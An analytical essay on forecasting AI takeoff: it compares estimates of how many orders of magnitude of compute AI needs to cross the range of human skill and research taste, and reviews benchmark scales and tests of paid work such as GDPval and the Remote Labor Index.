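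The two models roughly agree at the level of a good professional but diverge above it, because people become scarce much faster than exponentially in the tail of a bell curve. The table shows how much one OOM adds under each model, depending on where the AI starts.

| Starting level, in SDs above the median | Improvement in rank from 1.2 SDs | SDs gained from a 20-fold improvement in rank |
|---|---|---|
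| 1.5 | 19-fold | 1.2 |
| 2 | 33-fold | 1.05 |
| 3 | 100-fold | 0.8 |
| 4 | 320-fold | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1,000-fold | 0.55 |

In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median. Near that level, an AI improves half as fast on the rank model as on the SD model. Greenblatt thinks the rank model may fit better there, because the SD model predicts faster progress through the range of top humans than he expects from how long past AIs took to cross the human range.

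Above the human range, he prefers to measure ability in SDs. Using Go again as his example, he supposes that the best program developers could now build is 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point at which programs first beat the best human, and he believes it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. At a 20-fold improvement per OOM, the rank model takes about seven OOMs to reach that level, which is too slow if the true distance is three OOMs but not if it is eight. The example also concerns only ordinary play, since people have beaten superhuman programs with the ring attack.

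The rank model and the SD model start from the same AI and the same compute, but they give very different forecasts over six OOMs. The rank model puts the AI about level with the best researcher from ten million Earths. The SD model puts it about 11 SDs above the median, a level that about one person in 5 × 10^27 would reach if the bell curve continued that far.

### Six orders of magnitude or two

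Greenblatt's rate gives a very different gap from Davidson's when applied to the same range of ability. Davidson's main calculation from brain size covers IQs from 45 to 155, a range of 7.3 standard deviations.

| Source of the rate | SDs per OOM | OOMs needed for 7.3 SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| Greenblatt, from AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 1.8 to 3.7 |
| Greenblatt, from brain size | 2 to 6 | 1.2 to 3.7 |
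| Davidson, from brain size | 3.7 | 2 |

Davidson's simple calculation, which assumes no help from AI, gives about two and a half years to cross a gap of two OOMs and almost 13 years to cross one of 6.1 OOMs. If language models are the better guide to how AI improves, the estimate of two OOMs based on brain size is far too low, even before allowing for AI's uneven strengths.

However, the comparison mixes two kinds of SD. Davidson's are SDs of the whole population, while Greenblatt's 1.2 refers to people within one profession, who usually differ less from each other. If IQ has an SD of 10 points within a profession instead of 15, a gain of 1.2 SDs is worth 12 points instead of 18, and covering 110 points takes 9.2 OOMs instead of 6.1. Greenblatt acknowledges that he switches between the two, since some of his evidence comes from exams such as the SAT, which people take before entering a profession.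 He doubts that this matters much compared with the other errors. He may be right about his own question, but the difference could add three OOMs to the answer to Davidson's.

The 1.2 figure also applies to AI that already matches top professionals, with developers spending part of each OOM on extra copies and speed. At the lower end of Davidson's range, the rate might be higher if developers gave up the extra copies and speed.

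### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the *AI 2027* calculation with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It simulates AI research continuously and includes the growth in compute that the earlier forecast left out. The first milestone is now an automated coder, which can replace a company's coding staff but need not work 30 times as fast. After that point, progress depends mainly on research taste, because a company with unlimited coders still has a limited supply of chips on which to run experiments. A researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment:

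research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The model sets a median researcher's taste at 1 and assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.70. In between, and beyond, taste grows exponentially:

taste = 3.70^(SDs above the median ÷ 3.1)

Each SD therefore multiplies taste by about 1.53. An AI's position in SDs rises linearly with the logarithm of its effective compute, so its taste grows as a power of effective compute. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average taste of everyone who remains. That average rises slowly while AI is replacing weak researchers, then quickly once AI has passed the strong ones.

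Averaging probably underrates the best people, who can set the direction for everyone else. Lifland has agreed that another formula might be better and said the team ran out of time to change it.

Whether progress accelerates without more chips depends on two numbers. One, written m, is the number of doublings of taste that each doubling of effective compute brings. The other, β, measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If taste is the only thing improving, then:

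time for one doubling of research speed ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(β/m − 1)

When m is larger than β, the ratio is below 1, so each doubling comes faster than the last. The project calls this a taste-only singularity. With its median settings, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations.

With m at 0.248, ten times as much effective compute multiplies taste by 1.77. Each SD multiplies taste by 1.53, so this is a gain of about 1.35 SDs, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. The next table varies only the SDs per OOM.

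| SDs per OOM | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 1.2, Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.35 |
| 1.35, implied by the model's median settings | 1.2 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3, within Greenblatt's ranges from brains and Go | 0.74 |
| 3.7, Davidson's rate from brain size | 0.69 |

Takeoff speeds itself up if the ratio is above about 1.7 SDs per OOM. Below that, it needs more chips to continue at the same pace. The estimates from brains and Go are above this threshold, and those from language models on exams are below it. The *AI 2027* forecast had a ratio of about 0.7, which fits the bottom row. The rows use SDs from different groups of people, so their exact positions are uncertain.

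AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between its two forecasts to the rate at which AI's research taste improves. In the earlier 2025 calculation, this rate was implicit in the guess of four years. For the new model, the team estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures. AlphaGo crossed the professional range in Go about 30 times as fast as chess programs crossed the professional range in chess, so a forecaster has to decide whether AI's progress in research taste will be more like its progress in Go or in chess.

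As a result, the model's takeoffs vary widely. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raises the second figure to 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. In January 2026 the team corrected an error in its comparison with *AI 2027*, and the correction made the new model's takeoff slightly slower than first published.

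A forecaster who only wants a date for full automation does not need a measure of taste. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that people work only on the tasks AI cannot do yet. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, the labour on each remaining task is the total divided by 1 − f. This is 100 times the original amount at 99% automation and infinite at 100%, so the formula cannot describe the later part of the takeoff, which begins at that point. The main reason to use a scale of taste is that it continues past the level of the best human, but the forecast then depends on what the scale means above that level.

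### Does the bell curve matter?

In the AI Futures Model, the assumption that skill follows a bell curve is close to a convention. The team finds the percentile that an AI would occupy among human researchers and converts it to a number of SDs on a bell curve. Skill measured this way follows a bell curve whatever the researchers are like, even though bell curves fit publications and awards badly. The substantial assumption is that every SD multiplies taste by the same factor.

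A useful alternative is a power law, in which taste grows by a constant factor each time a researcher's rank improves tenfold. When it is fitted to the same two points, 1 at the median and 3.70 at the 99.9th percentile, the two rules differ little among real researchers. At the 90th percentile, taste is 1.7 under the exponential rule and 1.4 under the power law. But at 9.3 SDs above the median, where the model would place a superintelligent AI researcher if the best human is at 3.1 SDs, taste is about 50 under the exponential rule and about 14,000 under the power law.

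The team surveyed 12 people on this, comparing the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. If every SD counts equally, the ratio is 1. The median answer was 1.01 assuming respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 assuming they had 100 in mind. The power law above would give about 1.27 for 1,000 researchers. The survey therefore favours the exponential rule, but it relies on 12 people's impressions of their colleagues, and Lifland advises treating it with great caution.

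Companies try to reject applicants below some standard, so their weakest researcher may be much closer to the median than their best one is. Kokotajlo and Lifland see signs of this asymmetry in salaries but left it out for lack of time. It has little effect on forecasts above the median, but it could shorten the period in which AI replaces the weakest researchers.

### Past the best human

An AI that is better than every existing researcher has no percentile among them. AI Futures Project extends the scale by imagining unlimited samples from the process that produced those researchers, as if there were many parallel Earths. An AI that matches the best person from a million Earths gets that person's percentile.

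Greenblatt guesses that human variation ends about 7 to 9 SDs above the median, because of physical limits on the brain, but his own forecast reaches 11. If he is right about the limit, adding more Earths to the thought experiment would not produce anyone at that level. He suggests treating SDs there as an extrapolation of whatever underlying cause makes people differ. But if harmful mutations are a large part of that cause, as Grace argued, this source of improvement ends once a brain is free of them. AI improves in other ways, so human SDs would measure the size of its improvement but have no connection to how it improves.

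Each additional SD of ability may also bring a smaller gain. In some tasks, such as adding up a bill, being far better than the best person brings almost nothing. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect plenty of room above the best researchers because the gains show no sign of levelling off near the top. They speculate that the best possible human might be as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above their ordinary peers, or about ten times better at getting results from experiments. They base this on an analogy with things that have lasted a long time and will probably last as long again, and they imagine finding such a person by searching a thousand or a million Earths. The team's figures have since become more modest. On the later model's assumptions, the best researcher from a million Earths would be only about three times as good as the best from one.

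The AI Futures Model includes an upper limit on taste, which makes growth slower than exponential as AI approaches it. Nobody has evidence for where that limit lies. This uncertainty matters little for Davidson's gap, whose upper end is AI that works as well as a human professional, but it does matter for forecasts of how much happens in the year after AI reaches that level.

Greenblatt describes a method that avoids converting compute into SDs. Forecasters could wait until AI has gone from the level of a median employee to that of the best few researchers, and measure how long that took. If it took two years and the following year brought five years' worth of progress, AI would improve by another two and a half such gaps. Forecasters would have to correct for any help that AI gave while it was crossing the first gap. If AI crossed it in one year but tripled the speed of progress during that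 year, the year would count as three, and five years' worth of progress would bring only 1.7 gaps. Forecasters also could not use the method until AI had nearly automated research, which is too late for most purposes.

### Does AI skill vary as human skill does?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a person's exam score in SDs gives some indication of how they would do at a job. AI's abilities are much less correlated. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised scores by 0.5 SDs on the SAT and 1.9 SDs in calculus. An AI could gain several SDs on tests of coding and mathematics while its research taste hardly improved, in which case no single rate would describe its progress.

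Greenblatt accepts that an AI that matches top experts overall may be far superhuman at some parts of their work, and that comparing it with the range of human employees could turn out to be unnatural. The AI Futures Model accounts for some of this unevenness by treating coding and taste separately. It still uses a single number for taste, though choosing a direction for a whole team and noticing that a result looks suspicious are different skills.

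A more basic problem is that nobody had measured taste itself when the team set a rate for its improvement. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, makes this criticism of forecasts of automated research in general. Forecasters extrapolate trends in things that are easy to measure, such as compute, because they have had little direct evidence of how close AI is to doing AI research.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, an attempt to test directly whether language models can tell which research approaches will pay off before anyone carries them out. As a stand-in for the right answer, its creators rank papers by how quickly they gather citations, measured by the slope of a straight line fitted to the counts over time. They conclude that the models are not superhuman. Citation speed is a rough measure, since a paper can collect citations because it is fashionable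 or because its authors are famous. But if researchers repeated a test of this kind over several generations of models and compared the results with those of researchers of known standing, they could replace the borrowed rate with a measured one.

Human variation also leaves out ways in which AI differs from any person. A company can run many copies of its best AI researcher, and whether this makes up for mediocre taste depends on how well research divides into parallel work. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosive takeoff even after AI has automated research. Tighter limits would make the outcome depend more on the quality of each copy, and so on the SDs per OOM, which forecasters currently estimate at anywhere from about one to six.

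## Language models' passage through the human range

The evidence from brains and games either covers a single skill or lumps all skills together. Language models do many kinds of task, and people have taken some of the same tests. Researchers can therefore use the scores to test two estimates of the gap, the one to three orders of magnitude (OOMs) inferred from the range of human ability and the four OOMs that Davidson settled on for all cognitive work.

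### One scale for many tests

AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Each benchmark is useful for a few years at most, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one long scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The scale can compare two models that took different tests, as long as scores from enough other models link those tests.

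The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, measured in the same units:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles can have Elo ratings as players do. A benchmark's slope is how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

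The formula doesn't use dates or compute, but the best models' capability has risen in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The rise may have sped up, because when Ho and colleagues allowed the line to bend once, the rate was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. However, their method also finds accelerations in 38% of simulations that contain none, so the bend is not certain.

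To relate capability to compute, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families of LLaMA models, with four models in each:

capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of the algorithms

Ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 units. Estimates for the three individual families range from 0.28 to 0.46, so the true number of OOMs could be about a sixth lower or two-fifths higher than the number calculated using 0.39.

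### Adding people to the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the scale by treating each group as a model. It collected human scores that other researchers had published for the same benchmarks and sorted them into tiers.

| Tier | Capability | Human scores behind it | When AI passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), 88.4% on ScienceQA, 79.7% on TriviaQA | Late 2022 |
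| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond (advanced science, answered by people from other fields), 96.8% on GSM8K (school mathematics), 40% on MATH, 72.4% on OSWorld (using a computer) | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA Diamond in their own field, 89.8% on MMLU | 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 79.6% on a finance test | Not yet in early 2026 |
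| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on MATH, 90% on GeoBench (locating photographs) | Projected for October 2027 |

Language models went from average human to domain expert in two to three years, whereas chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion. But the tiers of human skill used for language models are based on very few measurements. The top tier consists of one mathematician, who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one player of a geography game. The mathematician scored 90% on the whole MATH test, but the Lab entered this as a score on the hardest level, where the true score was probably lower. The 89.8% for experts on MMLU is an estimate by the benchmark's creators. In a later version, the Lab moved the mathematician down to domain expert and reassigned the MMLU estimate to top high-school students.

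Small errors in such scores can greatly change a tier's estimated capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, scoring 95% instead of 90% means 0.75 more units of capability, or over a year of AI progress. The generalists' 21.9% on GPQA Diamond is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it is weak evidence of how far the questions were beyond them.

The order of the tiers also depends on which benchmarks the Lab included. It left out eight that are easy for people but were hard for AI, such as tests of common sense. When it put them back, the average human ranked above the domain expert. This happened because the scale rates tests by how hard they are for AI, and average people had mostly taken those eight tests, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests.

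The dates are also uncertain. In the original fit by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 was slightly above the Lab's figure for skilled generalists in March 2023, about a year before the Lab says AI passed them. The two fits give models slightly different scores, and a difference of a tenth of a unit is enough to explain the disagreement. The projection for top performers (October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028) requires faster progress than the long-run trend. Going from GPT-5's score of 2.81 in the Lab's fit (August 2025) to 4.53 by October 2027 takes almost 0.8 units a year. At the long-run rate of 0.55, AI would reach 4.53 in autumn 2028.

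The Lab warns that scoring at expert level on these tests does not mean a model can replace experts, whose work involves ambiguity, other people and long projects. METR's time horizons illustrate how large the difference can be. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that it rises steeply with capability:

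time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives about two hours for a model at the domain expert's 2.54 and five seconds for a model at the average human's 0.55. Average people can do tasks longer than five seconds, so a model that matches their test scores does not match their ability to work.

### From tiers to orders of magnitude

The distance between two tiers can be converted into effective compute either by dividing the difference in capability by 0.39 units per OOM or by multiplying the time AI took to cross it by the yearly growth of effective compute. The trend of 0.55 units a year equals 1.4 OOMs a year. About 0.8 of these come from better algorithms, which Ho and colleagues estimate reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year. The remaining 0.65 or so would correspond to training runs growing about 4.5-fold each year.

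| Range | OOMs from capability | Years | OOMs from years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human to skilled generalist | 2.6 (2.1 to 3.6) | About 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Skilled generalist to domain expert | 2.6 (2.2 to 3.6) | 1 to 2 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Average human to domain expert | 5.1 (4.3 to 7.2) | 2 to 3 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Domain expert to top performer | 5.1 (4.3 to 7.2) | 2 to 3, projected | 2.8 to 4.2 |

The calendar method gives smaller estimates because the Lab's dates imply faster progress than the long-run trend. The capability method is more direct, but it applies a rate measured on Meta's models to a scale that the Lab refitted.

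The range that matters for automation runs from the weakest worker worth employing to a competent professional. Of these ranges, skilled generalist to domain expert is the closest to it. It spans 1.4 to 3.6 OOMs, mostly within the one to three estimated from brains and Go. Starting from the average human gives about three to seven OOMs, which includes Davidson's estimate of four. That agreement is largely accidental, because his estimate is meant to cover differences between tasks, and the Lab removed the benchmarks on which those differences were most obvious.

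If training runs keep growing by 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, they would cross a gap of four OOMs in less than three years, even without extra help from AI. Davidson's simple calculation assumed slower growth and gave seven and a half years. However, developers may not be able to keep increasing their training runs this quickly.

### Four scales instead of one

People who are good at hard tasks are usually good at easy ones too. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can also say which way a ball will roll. Language models often manage the first and fail the second, and no single scale can represent this. The Lab's 2026 version therefore gives each model and each group of people four separate abilities. Benchmarks draw on the four in different proportions, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

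The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did. The next table gives its main results as of late August 2026.

| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | The best AI compared with people | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every tier | – |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and freelance work | About level with skilled generalists | Committee of experts by mid-2027 |
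| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and physical puzzles, such as ARC-AGI-2 | About level with skilled generalists | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | Tests such as OpenBookQA | Unknown, because nobody had run them on recent models | – |

On the science tests, every model since 2023 scored above the human tiers. Their lead reflects the breadth of what they remember more than their ability to do science. For example, the hazardous chemistry test covers the whole subject, while a chemist knows one part of it well. Specialists with doctorates scored 43% on that test, and the best model scored 81%.

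AI passed domain experts in scientific knowledge by 2023, and the Lab projects that it will pass them in fluid intelligence in spring 2027. At 1.4 OOMs a year, the three or four years between those dates amount to roughly four to six OOMs. Within fluid intelligence, going from domain expert to top performer should take a little over a year, or under two OOMs. This conversion is rough because AI improves at different speeds on different abilities. But the gap between abilities is much larger than the gap between domain experts and top performers within one ability, as Davidson supposed when he raised his estimates to account for AI's uneven strengths.

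A forecaster's estimate of how many OOMs it takes to cross "the human range" therefore depends on the mix of tests. If most of them are science questions, AI crossed the whole range almost as soon as language models were any good, but if most are puzzles, it was still in the middle of the range in August 2026. An average over both would look like steady progress through the tiers, even though no individual ability had progressed that way.

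The four-ability results depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test and test-taker have a score, and many arrangements of abilities fit the data equally well, so the Lab had to assume that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything and that new models in a series tend to improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of its ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the best AI was still below the average human in fluid intelligence and was about to pass every tier in agentic work. The human tiers for agentic work are based on only a handful of scores, so the dates in that column are the least reliable.

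### Two benchmarks of paid work

To tell where AI stands between 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, forecasters need tests of paid work, but the two prominent ones give very different results. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks in GDPval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), it did so on 6.3% of projects.

OpenAI's *GDPval* tests AI models on 1,320 tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026). According to Epoch AI, it covers 44 occupations, which are the highest-paid, mainly digital ones in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Typical tasks include preparing a price quote for a client and compiling a report on an insurance claim. An expert compares the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Scores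 have risen roughly linearly over time. The best model in the original results won or tied 47% of comparisons, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

The *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on the website Upwork. The average fee was $633 and the median was $200, according to Scale Labs. Projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web applications. Three evaluators decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

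The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. An early report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI打工大排行* (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1% because evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects at that point. If it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%, still well above any other model's.

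Better models explain only part of this rise. The evaluators also gave the newer models more time, more professional software and a second AI agent that criticised each piece of work until the first agent had improved it. They raised the spending limit per project from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. An employer could make the same changes, so the higher scores are the better guide to what AI can readily do. But they make improvement look faster than it would with a fixed setup.

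### Why the scores differ so much

Length doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on RLI than on GDPval, although an RLI project took a person 29 hours on average and a GDPval task takes seven. If a project had 11 independent parts and a model did each part acceptably 85% of the time, it would complete only 17% of such projects. But the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded about as often on long projects as on shorter ones. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person and beyond current models, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes a model minutes.

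A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, also counts against length. Brand and Burnham compared all three benchmarks in February 2026, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing in 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly visual and audio work |
| Where tasks come from | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Real freelance projects |
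| Files supplied | Only the relevant ones | Many irrelevant ones too | Only the relevant ones |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best AI score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, but AI did much worse on it than on GDPval. APEX-Agents selected tasks for difficulty and made the AI search through cluttered folders, whereas GDPval supplies only what each task requires.

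The kind of output required probably matters most for the RLI. GDPval tasks mainly require documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models can produce as text or code. RLI projects require 3D models, videos and sound, and the language model must often operate graphical software and look carefully at the result. At the index's launch, evaluators judged 46% of failed projects to be of poor quality and found missing or unfinished parts in 36%. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the underlying 3D model was malformed.

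Another explanation, from Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, is that GDPval gives unusually detailed instructions, while freelance clients leave a lot unsaid. Brand and Burnham see less difference between the two benchmarks in this respect, because both supply all the information needed. Neither lets the AI ask questions, though people doing such work often can.

The scoring rule explains little of the difference, since both benchmarks have experts compare the AI's work with a person's and both figures count ties as successes. Automated graders would make the gap look smaller. The Center for AI Safety tuned one to agree with people on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% on the RLI instead of 6.3% because the grader couldn't operate the software well enough to find the faults. Artificial Analysis (2026) places GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Fable 5 on its own version of GDPval. The version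 that Brand and Burnham describe uses an AI judge and compares models only with each other, so such rankings don't measure how close either model is to a professional.

### Has AI reached 20%?

The GDPval and RLI scores each cover only part of cognitive work, whereas Davidson counts every cognitive task and weights it by pay. GDPval leaves out most occupations and any task that depends on a company's internal knowledge. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves direct client contact, such as tutoring, or takes a long time to evaluate. It also gives a $100 project the same weight as a $10,000 one.

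Suppose some of the economy's cognitive work resembles GDPval and the rest resembles the RLI. GPT-5.5 would then match professionals on 20% of the total if 17% of the work were like GDPval. That condition is easy to meet, so on this reading AI may already have reached the lower end of Davidson's gap.

But a success rate of 85% across many tasks is different from being able to do 85% of them. An employer who can't tell in advance which reports will be bad has to pay someone to check them all. With a limit of $150 per project and a success rate of 15.8% on the RLI, Fable 5 would cost up to about $950 for each acceptable result. That is more than the average freelancer's fee, and it doesn't include the time spent finding the acceptable results. A client could reduce this cost by using Fable 5 only for the kinds of project at which it usually succeeds. Davidson's condition that AI must be able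 to do a task *readily* therefore excludes many of the tasks that AI sometimes does well.

Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change jobs without fully automating them, and that people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. This fits Davidson's argument that obstacles to partial automation delay the 20% point. It is unclear whether AI was slightly below or above 20% in mid-2026, but it was far from 100%, since the best model still failed more than four-fifths of the RLI's projects.

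Researchers also disagree about how AI will master the remaining tasks. In Davidson's toy model, AI masters them one at a time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such sudden changes in more than 6,000 work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found few. AI mostly improved gradually and on many tasks at once. If that continues, AI could become reliable enough for employers on many tasks at about the same time, which would make the gap narrow. However, the study covered only text-based tasks that language models can attempt, which excludes the visual and audio work where AI does worst on the RLI.

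### Today's training runs in 2020-FLOP

In Davidson's central scenario, the 20% point comes at 10^32 2020-FLOP and AGI at 10^36. Comparing actual models with these numbers requires multiplying their training compute by the progress in algorithms since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, making it one of the largest training runs with a published figure. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress is a factor of six a year. Another of their estimates, which follows the models with the most efficient algorithms, has a low end of a factor of three a year.

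| Training run | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, with the algorithms of mid-2025 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 3.9 × 10^30 |
| The same number of FLOP, with the algorithms of October 2026 | 4.8 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^31 |
| A run 6.5 times larger, with the algorithms of October 2026 | 3.1 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^32 |

The last row is an extrapolation in which the largest training run kept growing by a factor of 4.5 a year after Grok 4. It does not describe any particular model.

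Grok 4 was 1.4 to 2.9 OOMs short of Davidson's 20% point and 5.4 to 6.9 OOMs short of AGI. If the extrapolation is right, the largest runs of autumn 2026 are either slightly past the 20% point or about 1.5 OOMs below it, in which case the largest runs would reach it by early 2028. Both possibilities are compatible with the results on GDPval and the RLI, so these results don't contradict his figure of 10^32, though they could have. If AI had been doing most freelance projects by 2025, for example, the figure would have been much too high.

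The comparison also lowers the upper limit on the gap, which Davidson put at almost nine OOMs with AGI at 10^36. The AI of mid-2025 was probably still below 20% automation, since the best agent completed 2.5% of RLI projects that autumn. If so, the gap is less than 6.9 OOMs at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and less than 5.4 at the faster one. A gap of eight OOMs, which he considered plausible, would then require AGI to take more than 10^36.

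All of this depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. Across the three LLaMA families, the estimates by Ho and colleagues range from no progress to a 50-fold gain per year. Over five years, those extremes put Grok 4 between 5 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^35 2020-FLOP, a range more than twice as wide as Davidson's gap in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

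Better measurements could reduce that uncertainty, but they would not test the assumption behind the unit. Nobody will train a model with 2020 algorithms on 10^30 FLOP to see whether it equals Grok 4. The 10^36 figure for AGI can't be tested either, because a model's scores on today's tasks don't show how much compute the hardest remaining ones need. The 20% point is easier to test. Researchers could sample tasks from the whole economy in proportion to pay, have professionals judge whether AI does each one reliably enough to use, and repeat the exercise with each new generation of models. They would then know when AI passed 20%, how much compute it took, and how quickly the percentage rose afterward.
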